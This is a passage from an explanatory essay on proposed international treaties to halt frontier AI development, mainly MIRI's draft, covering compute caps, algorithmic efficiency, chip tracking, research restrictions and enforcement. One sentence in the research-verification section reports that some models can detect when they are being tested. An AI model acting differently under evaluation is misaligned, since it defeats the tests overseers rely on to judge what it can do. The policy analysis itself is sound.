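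Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, developers under a fixed cap could train models that would originally have taken ten times the cap after about 2.1 years, and a hundred times the cap after about 4.2. If states had fixed the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025, developers could legally have built models by early 2030 that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP when the cap began.

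The cluster limit would also become less effective over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example at the same rate, in which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a model that needs sixteen H100s, MIRI's limit, would need about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

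Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as it did the year before. More people can therefore afford sixteen H100-equivalents, although the number of operations in a training run doesn't change. Aguirre expects rules of this kind to cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve, and perhaps eventually individual processors.

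### How fast the erosion is

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Some later work supports it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of running, rather than training, models that reached a given benchmark score also fell about threefold a year. This estimate excludes the effect of cheaper hardware and uses only openly available models, to limit the influence of price competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

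Other recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. The resulting central estimate is about sixfold a year, with a very wide range.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, questioned the threefold figure a month later. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by capability and measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each level fell. The median across levels was a sixteenfold fall each year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was nearly sixtyfold. His overall estimate was twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and 200-fold.

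As an example, he compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. It used roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below MIRI's cap, while the older model was well above the cap.

A commenter called the method unreliable because its results for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the progress. But the commenter agreed that threefold was too low, and expected the compute needed to match one leading DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold in a year.

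Scher's measure is the relevant one for a treaty because a cap is supposed to keep a dangerous capability out of reach of anyone training below it, even as others learn to reproduce that capability with less compute. Scher distinguishes this catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because developers can learn from the first model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable.

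Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. For each estimate, the last column of the table shows how long it would take until a model trained at MIRI's cap could match Grok 4, if the rate held.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Cap permits 10 times more | Cap permits 100 times more | Cap permits a match for Grok 4 |
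|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 year | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | Aaron Scher's overall view | 9 months | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

These rates come from a period when developers were using more compute every year, which a cap would end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer was about 6 times more efficient than an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as training runs get larger, rather than from a steady supply of new ones. If so, progress would slow once a treaty stopped training runs from growing.

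This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but they should not rely on it. The experiments were tiny, and the study extrapolated their results by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for much of the progress, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap. AI that does AI research could also speed up the search for better methods.

### Revising the limits

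The proposals differ in how often officials would review the cap and on what evidence. Miotti's 2023 treaty would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and a future agency could lift the ban on the largest runs if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. An annual meeting would be frequent enough at a threefold yearly rate, but at a twentyfold rate the cap would drift by a factor of twenty between meetings. Two researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite recommend a review every couple of months.

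Article XIII of MIRI's draft lets its technical body test any model trained within the limits. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP begin to show abilities that once took 10²⁴, officials would know that the cap now allows more capable models than before, and could propose a lower one. They would also look for better ways of using old models, such as new prompting methods, and examine training data for signs that a developer was preparing a model for dangerous tasks. In an emergency, the body could lower a threshold immediately, but the governments in charge would have to approve the change later.

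Tests measure only what declared developers have achieved. A secret project with better methods wouldn't submit its models, so officials would have to set the cap lower than the test results alone would suggest. The cap also can't keep falling indefinitely. If training efficiency tripled each year, the Strict Threshold would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years to compensate. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the same drop would be needed in two years. At the lower threshold, training that had originally needed only approval would be illegal, and sixteen H100s could reach the prohibited level in two weeks.

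### Three other designs

Other proposals use compute thresholds for different purposes:

| Proposal | Threshold | What happens above it | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Regulation above the first, prohibition above the second | Yearly conference of states, later an agency |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference | Prohibition until states agree to lift it | An international agency, which may lower or raise it |
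| Scholefield and colleagues, Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Not yet fixed | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes |

Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty sets the same cap as MIRI's, 10²⁴ FLOP, but also applies it to existing models. It forbids states to allow the development, transfer, possession or use of any system above the cap, whereas MIRI would let people keep using existing models. If the treaty came into force unchanged, companies would have to withdraw DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 and dozens of other systems. The treaty also sets a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as risk assessments and outside audits. This threshold is so low that sixteen H100s could reach it in about a day and a half.

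Aguirre's limit on training compute is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. When he published it in March 2025, it exceeded the compute used to train any known model, and it is still twice the estimate for Grok 4. But at fivefold yearly growth, a developer would have passed it about five months after Grok 4. In his example, the United States first asks companies to stop any run that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, companies must register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. An agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips then makes the limit international law.

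His second limit caps the computation used to run any one AI system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Aguirre wants to prevent an AI from operating too quickly for people to supervise. The limit does not restrict how long a system can run, so a slower system could do the same amount of computation over a longer period.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses compute only to decide which models need close examination. Scholefield and colleagues would let the AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, and the institutes could add other criteria, such as a model's expected capabilities. The institutes would test models at intervals during training, with access to their internal workings. Unlike some other proposals, the treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory.

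Existing laws have used compute in a similar way. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and an American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither banned training above its threshold. This approach makes a badly set threshold less harmful, because a harmless model above it needs an audit but can still go ahead. But it depends on auditors recognising danger in time. They may find that a model answers biology questions well and still not know whether it could help an amateur make a weapon.

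### Compute as a proxy for capability

Critics say compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and there are clear examples. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointing release of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of early 2025. An Epoch AI analyst said it couldn't match a smaller Anthropic model at coding. Each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke this pattern, which would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for its pretraining. The two Qwen models are even more awkward for MIRI's cap, which would have forbidden the weaker one and allowed the stronger.

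Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer can't yet estimate a model's capabilities before training it, as it can with compute. Scholefield and colleagues review other measures, but the number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute, and there is no standard way to measure data quality.

A cap also works without ranking models correctly, as long as it is low enough that no model below it is dangerous. It may block some inefficient models that are harmless, but this doesn't make it less safe. The Qwen case shows how quickly a cap can become less reliable. Compute remains usable as a limit if officials keep the cap well below the level they consider dangerous and revise it quickly, which becomes much harder if methods improve tenfold or more each year.

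### Gains from post-training and inference

Some of the largest recent improvements in AI have come after pretraining, when developers train a model to reason through problems or let it work longer on each question. A cap that covered only pretraining compute would not limit either method.

MIRI's draft covers the first of these. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and estimates for the two models suggest this took several times 10²³ FLOP. The post-training limit would probably have prevented it. But Articles II and IV have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer might split one large job into many smaller ones, and would not have to report those below 10²² FLOP. Aguirre's method avoids this problem by adding all fine-tuning to the model's total.

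Inference is harder to monitor than training, because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on just a few. MIRI would let people run existing models freely. Barnett argues that if a model is dangerous only when it runs for a very long time on a great many chips, it will need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. If a few chips are enough to make a model dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference as well, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

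His plan therefore assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, a category in which he includes models that can substantially help to develop dangerous successors. This assumption is much less secure than when MIRI published its draft, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. If it is already false, a cap on training alone would come too late.

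### The cost of a low cap

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would bar companies from training new general-purpose models with as much compute as the ones people already use for programming, translation and research. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the limit.

MIRI responds that people would keep the existing models and that specialised systems could obtain exemptions. This would preserve most of what AI can do when the treaty takes effect, but not the improvements people would otherwise have gained. The restrictions on research would prevent many that might have come from better methods. A company that wanted to build a better general assistant would have no obvious exemption to apply for.

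Raising the cap to Aguirre's level of 10²⁷ FLOP would avoid much of this downside. But it would also allow models larger than any in Epoch AI's list, which Scher and colleagues would consider a serious risk. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress, the difference between the two caps is equivalent to three years of improvements in methods. The choice between them depends mainly on how close someone thinks current models are to being dangerous, and measuring compute can't settle that question.

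## How chips and research would be checked

A government that accepts a cap on training compute will want evidence that its rivals are keeping to it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, argues that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can get that evidence. Articles V to X of MIRI's draft describe how states would get it. Most of the checks concern AI chips, because inspectors can count chips, watch them and switch them off. Research is harder to check because much of it needs only a few people and a small computer.

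### From production to destruction

Monitoring would start in the factory. Under Article VI, officials would follow each AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. China has begun to build its own supply chain, and inspectors would need access to that too.

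The precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, each could keep inspectors at the gates of the other's former missile plants around the clock. The inspectors could weigh any vehicles big enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them, but they could not go inside the plants. This worked because missiles are large. Nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside, so inspectors at the gate of a chip factory would learn little.

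Each sale would then be registered. The seller would give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval from the coalition's technical body, and inspectors could accompany the shipment. The body would normally approve sales between parties to the agreement and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could import a production line, leave the agreement and go on making chips for years.

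Nuclear exporters have followed similar rules for decades through the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The chip trade is more commercial, and chips are already being smuggled. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. Scher and colleagues put the total smuggled so far at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

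The buyer would then install the chip in a declared facility, as Article V requires for any cluster above the sixteen-chip limit. Each country would submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Companies would keep ownership, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

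START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also began with declarations. The two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their weapons, then carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. But START I limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, while the world has millions of AI chips, most of them owned by private companies.

Once the chip is running, inspectors would need to know what it is doing. Article VII lets them combine several kinds of evidence:

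- inspectors on site and tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power use, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms built into the chips
- the operator's own declarations, which inspectors could test by running some of the declared jobs again

Inspectors would mainly have to tell whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so slow connections can leave a cluster able to run models but not train them. If inspectors still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

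The IAEA already continuously monitors nuclear facilities on this scale, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals around the world. Seals give the agency much of the information it wants, because they can show that nobody has moved a container of uranium. They would be less useful for chips, which can switch from a permitted job to a prohibited one without leaving their racks.

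Military sites would also be hard to check. The draft allows more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive data centres, though Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might find this unfair. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, but he doubts that leaders today would accept as much for AI.

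Under MIRI's draft, broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until officials had watched someone destroy them and issued a certificate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a closely matching process. Its members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. However, that treaty set out to abolish a whole class of weapons, while MIRI's draft would keep most AI chips in service.

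Destroying chips also doesn't delete the models trained on them. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training produces many copies. According to Barnett, nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. This is one reason he and his colleagues at MIRI want to prevent dangerous training rather than try to delete the models afterwards.

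### Finding the chips that already exist

Tracking new chips would miss those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Barnett adds that most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

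Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring should cover existing chips, even though new ones may soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored and not on their share of the total. A hidden cluster can train a prohibited model however many declared chips exist elsewhere. Asking owners to come forward would not be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was holding chips back.

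Investigators would begin with mandatory declarations and compare them with the sales records of chip makers, distributors and server companies. They could interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, watch the black market and the repair trade, and pay owners to hand over chips. Large sites are also hard to hide because of the power they use. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs transmission lines that satellites can photograph.

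MIRI's timetable takes the biggest clusters first:

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registering it | Time it would need to reach MIRI's cap | Evidence most useful to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | About a day or less | Satellite images, power use, sales records, site visits |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1 to 12 days | Sales records, site visits, whistleblowers |
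| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 days to 4 months | Sales records, site visits, whistleblowers |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 4 months to 2 years | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

Article V of the treaty gives countries 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. Negotiators would have to choose between them, and two years looks more realistic. Scher and colleagues write that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may become quite difficult.

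Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, an automated image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The threshold rests on this single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but MIRI's rules begin far lower, at sixteen chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to detect reliably, could exceed the cap in twelve days.

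The two authors could not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could keep a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Treaty drafters have also covered this part least, and two of the eight proposals the authors compared contain no measures for it.

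Human sources would have to fill much of this gap. Article X would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum, and void any contract that forbade them to speak. The nuclear treaties have no such protection, so an informant facing government retaliation has to rely on domestic law. Article X also relies on national intelligence agencies, as the IAEA's nuclear inspectors have done in pursuing undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

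If evidence pointed to a particular site, a country could request a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get in within 24 hours of approval, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives each member the right to a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory. The other member has no right to refuse, though no member has ever requested such an inspection.

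MIRI's version is weaker in that a challenge inspection would need consensus on the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block inspections of its own territory, which are the ones the other would most want. The draft lets both countries run independent verification efforts, but these would not include a right to enter a suspected site.

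### What works now and what still needs research

Inspectors could start with established methods: visiting a data centre, installing cameras, counting the chips and confirming that the power is off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the rules for declared facilities and new chips technically sufficient today, mainly because officials can always resort to the crude option of shutting a facility down or halting production. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or whether legal and commercial obstacles would appear first.

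Shutting down all AI chips would end the benefits of existing AI, so researchers are looking for ways to prove what chips are doing while they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study, proposes six layers of verification, some on the chips, some outside them and some relying on personnel. Most of the remaining work concerns the chips themselves.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest set of on-chip proposals, the Compute Pause Button, which is designed to stop training above an agreed amount of compute. The plan combines technical limits on chips, a system for tracing chips and their users, and legal controls such as export rules and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that each needs the other two. For example, a law cannot be enforced if nobody can see where the chips go, and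 a registry achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it.

The technical part includes five mechanisms. The research times are estimates from studies published in 2024:

| Mechanism | What it would do | Research needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure supervisor (flexHEG) | Watch a chip's work from inside a tamper-proof enclosure and enforce agreed limits | Several years | Long wait before anyone can deploy it |
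| FLOP cap | Stop a chip when it reaches a set amount of computation | Several years | Depends on the supervisor |
| Offline licensing | Give a chip a quota that runs out unless an authority renews it | Within a year | Firmware versions resist tampering poorly |
| Fixed set | Limit how many chips can work closely together | Under a year | Advances in distributed training weaken it |
| Model locking | Encrypt a trained model so that it runs only on approved chips | One to five years | Does not restrain the original developer |

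Enforcing a FLOP cap requires adding up the work done on thousands of chips. In Al Ramiah and colleagues' design, each supervisor counts the operations behind an intermediate result and attaches a digital receipt when it passes the result on. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the start of the training run and total the operations. Offline licensing is simpler, and Intel already does something similar by selling processors with features that it can switch on later through firmware.

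In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two proposals, the Pause Button and Aguirre's, include nothing for finding hidden chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready to deploy. Progress since then seems slow. Scher and colleagues relied on a 2024 estimate that on-chip controls able to hold up against a capable state were two to five years away, and in late 2025 they thought the remaining time had barely shrunk. In August 2026 Barnett wrote that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

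Location tracking is further along, though how well it would work depends on who is trying to evade it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require tracking, and describes the technology as proven and needing no hardware changes. Scher and colleagues expect firmware-based tracking to help against smugglers and private owners, but not against a determined government. Both assessments can be right, because tracking for export controls mostly has to stop smugglers, while tracking for a treaty has to be reliable enough to convince a rival state that the other side is complying.

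Another approach monitors a data centre's connections instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It reduces all the traffic to hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal its contents. The inspector receives only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The design doesn't require either side to trust a processor made by the other.

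The operator keeps the original data. Later the inspector picks some records at random, and the operator sends them to a secure facility, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the computation. If an operator has misreported a fraction *p* of the records, the chance that *k* random checks will catch at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles. That makes random checks practical even at very large sites. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months, but has not built one. The method can't detect undeclared data centres. It also depends on someone else guarding the building and on the secure facility reproducing AI computations exactly, which is still difficult.

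*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls to test some of these tools before any treaty exists. Officials could inspect foreign data centres by video, which is a fairly established technique, or ask buyers at short notice to send particular chips back, which would be new. Either would give governments practical experience, though a company that wants to keep buying American chips has more reason to cooperate than a rival superpower does.

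### Which research would be restricted

Even perfect control of chips would not be enough, because better methods would let developers train more capable AI within a fixed cap on computing power. Scher and colleagues also worry that alternatives to today's neural networks might need so little computing power that a limit on chips would hardly affect them.

Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of work:

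- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training across many separate sites, or for getting around the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A research division within the technical body would classify this work as either prohibited or controlled, with controlled research allowed to continue under monitoring. Work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would stay legal. The division could revise the boundaries as the field changed.

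The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovered it. A few governments held most of that knowledge at the time, whereas thousands of people in private companies and universities already know how to train large AI models, and much of what they know is public.

Article IX would have each country set up an agency to stay in contact with people whose work is close to restricted research. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The number of people to monitor is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. In 1994 governments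 set up an international centre to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and they could do the same for AI researchers who lost their jobs.

The list of approved techniques for larger training runs would also help, because an unfamiliar method would raise the question of where it came from.

### The June 2026 study of research verification

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examined these checks in more detail. He started from MIRI's draft and considered three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established AI company, and academics or small groups working on their own. He drew on precedents, related fields and knowledge of how AI research works to assemble 28 possible measures, which he ranked by his informal judgement of their costs and benefits, without running trials. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules,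 are not checks in the usual sense.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance review of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research out of circulation |

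Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. He would give whistleblowers stronger incentives to come forward, and cites the American securities regulator, which pays them 10% to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations he prefers automated checks. An AI could read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without showing the code to a foreign inspector. But inspectors would need to know that the review took place every time and that nobody had manipulated the AI.

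Scher thinks the hardest problem is a secret data centre, which doesn't have to be large. He cites a study in which Barnett found that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Under MIRI's draft, anyone could own that many chips without declaring them, so chip inspections would miss a lot of early research.

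Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and finding out which ones takes far more compute. Scher therefore highly values reviewing the training code used in monitored data centres. A secret group might develop a new method on its own chips, but it could not use the method on the largest clusters without showing it to inspectors. Code review would not help if the group already had enough hidden chips for the full training run.

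Scher thinks that making such research illegal would itself have a large effect, because investors would leave and most scientists obey the law. He guesses that total effort would drop to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. The size of the drop depends on enforcement, and a state-backed project would be less exposed to these pressures than a company.

Scher takes no position on which research should be illegal, although that choice would determine how hard the rules would be to check. He acknowledges that several measures, especially those for monitoring chips, need substantial development before anyone could use them. Testing finished models for unexplained gains could provide a warning but not proof, because evaluators can't reliably predict what a model should be able to do, and some models can detect when they are being tested. He also remains uncertain how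 easy research restrictions would be to verify.

### Freedom, secrets and automated research

Under Article VIII, parties could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. In the United States, it isn't clear that the government may impose these bans on private citizens. The Supreme Court's best chance to decide the question came in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case.

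Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but say this ban is necessary. They argue that it would be narrow outside AI, and that scientists have accepted limits before. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those limits were voluntary, though, and covered specific experiments that a biologist could recognise. An official applying Article VIII would have to judge whether research might materially advance AI toward superintelligence, and Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict.

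They also cite as a precedent the American arms-export rules that held back the private development and use of cryptography until 1996. The rules show that a government can restrict a field of computing for years, but critics could equally cite them, because people now rely on cryptography for everyday security. Scher also warns that governments could use some of his 28 measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. He considers whistleblower programmes the safest in this respect, while measures such as monitoring employees' computers would need strong safeguards.

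Companies would object to showing their code and data to officials from a rival country. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would read sensitive material on site or through a secure system that logged their access, and they could not remove data or storage devices. IAEA staff work under similar rules and face criminal penalties for leaks. Automated code review and hashed traffic could reduce the exposure further once they are ready.

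But Article X also says that the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This is meant to let each country reach its own conclusions, since neither would trust a summary. The safety of a company's secrets would then depend on both governments respecting the rules, and each has an interest in the other's AI industry. Negotiators could limit the clause to evidence about compliance, but that would leave each country somewhat less able to judge for itself.

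Automated research is a more basic problem, because Article IX relies on scientists whom inspectors can interview and who can become whistleblowers. If AI systems do the research, a secret project needs hardly any scientists and mainly needs chips and a capable model. Scher sees one advantage in this, because monitoring an AI closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Inspectors could screen what declared models are asked to do, or allow data centres to run only approved models. Both measures work only on chips that inspectors have found, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

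The surest remedy would be never to build models that can do AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might, for example, cap code at 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research skill. He notes that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The rule also wouldn't cover existing models that already do AI research.

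## Who would decide, enforce and end a halt

After inspectors report what they find, someone has to decide whether it breaks the rules and how to respond. MIRI's draft leaves most of those decisions to two governments.

### Two governments in charge

Article III sets up an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. The council sets policy, funds and approves the budget, and authorises challenge inspections. It acts by consensus, so either government can block a proposal. The council can invite other countries to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but they can't vote. Scher and colleagues think other powerful states might become full members, but leave the choice to negotiators.

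The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can recall them early. The body updates the definitions and thresholds, though either council member can veto its changes. In an urgent case, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

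Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. But the training cap has to keep falling as methods improve, so one government could loosen it in practice by refusing to approve a lower cap. Article III neither permits nor forbids the Director-General to renew an emergency change every thirty days.

Other members would have little control over the rules. Under Article XIV, the council can amend the agreement by consensus. The remaining governments may attend a review conference every three years and send recommendations, which the council can reject. A country such as Britain would accept limits that the United States and China could later rewrite without its consent. Scher and colleagues defend the small council, arguing that it can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI.

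Taiwan needs a separate arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement Taiwan already has for nuclear non-proliferation. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

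### From an inquiry to military action

Suppose American intelligence officers find signs of an undeclared data centre in another member country. Articles X to XII set out what could happen next:

| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The United States asks for an explanation and informs the council and the Director-General | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | Any member can ask |
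| The technical body gathers documents or holds closed technical sessions | None | The council |
| Inspectors visit the site | Access within 24 hours of approval | The council, by consensus |
| The council finds a violation and orders more monitoring, demands the surrender of chips or calls for sanctions | None | The council, by consensus |
| A state takes "Protective Actions" | After other measures, except in an emergency | Any member, with a council review |

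The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days to explain itself, twice as long as MIRI's draft does. Under the draft, the accused country and the country that requested the inspection must both accept the inspectors, and no country has to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before using force. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the training cap in about a day, so an illegal run might finish before the accused government had to reply.

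Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Article XII allows them when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to start. This test is easier to meet because Article II, like the If Anyone Builds It draft, presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits is aiming at superintelligence, even if the developer only wanted to build a better translation program.

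Except in an emergency, a government must try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before it uses force. If it does attack, it must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these requirements.

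The procedure works worst between the United States and China. Each can veto an inspection of its own territory and, apparently, a finding that it broke the rules. The accuser could then attack under Article XII, which any member can invoke on its own judgement. The council would review the attack, but the attacker could veto a finding against itself. A dispute between them could therefore go from an unanswered question to a military strike without a neutral ruling.

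Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for the use of force: the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested one in 2006, the Security Council responded with sanctions, which didn't stop its programme. A threat to bomb data centres would be more believable against a small state than against China or the United States.

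MIRI argues that governments alarmed by superintelligence might attack a rival's project with or without a treaty, and that the agreement gives them alternatives. Scher and colleagues add that explicit conditions strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder. But Article XII would also give a ready-made justification to governments that would not otherwise have attacked. The draft bases that justification on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises self-defence against armed attack, but many states would dispute that a training run qualifies as one.

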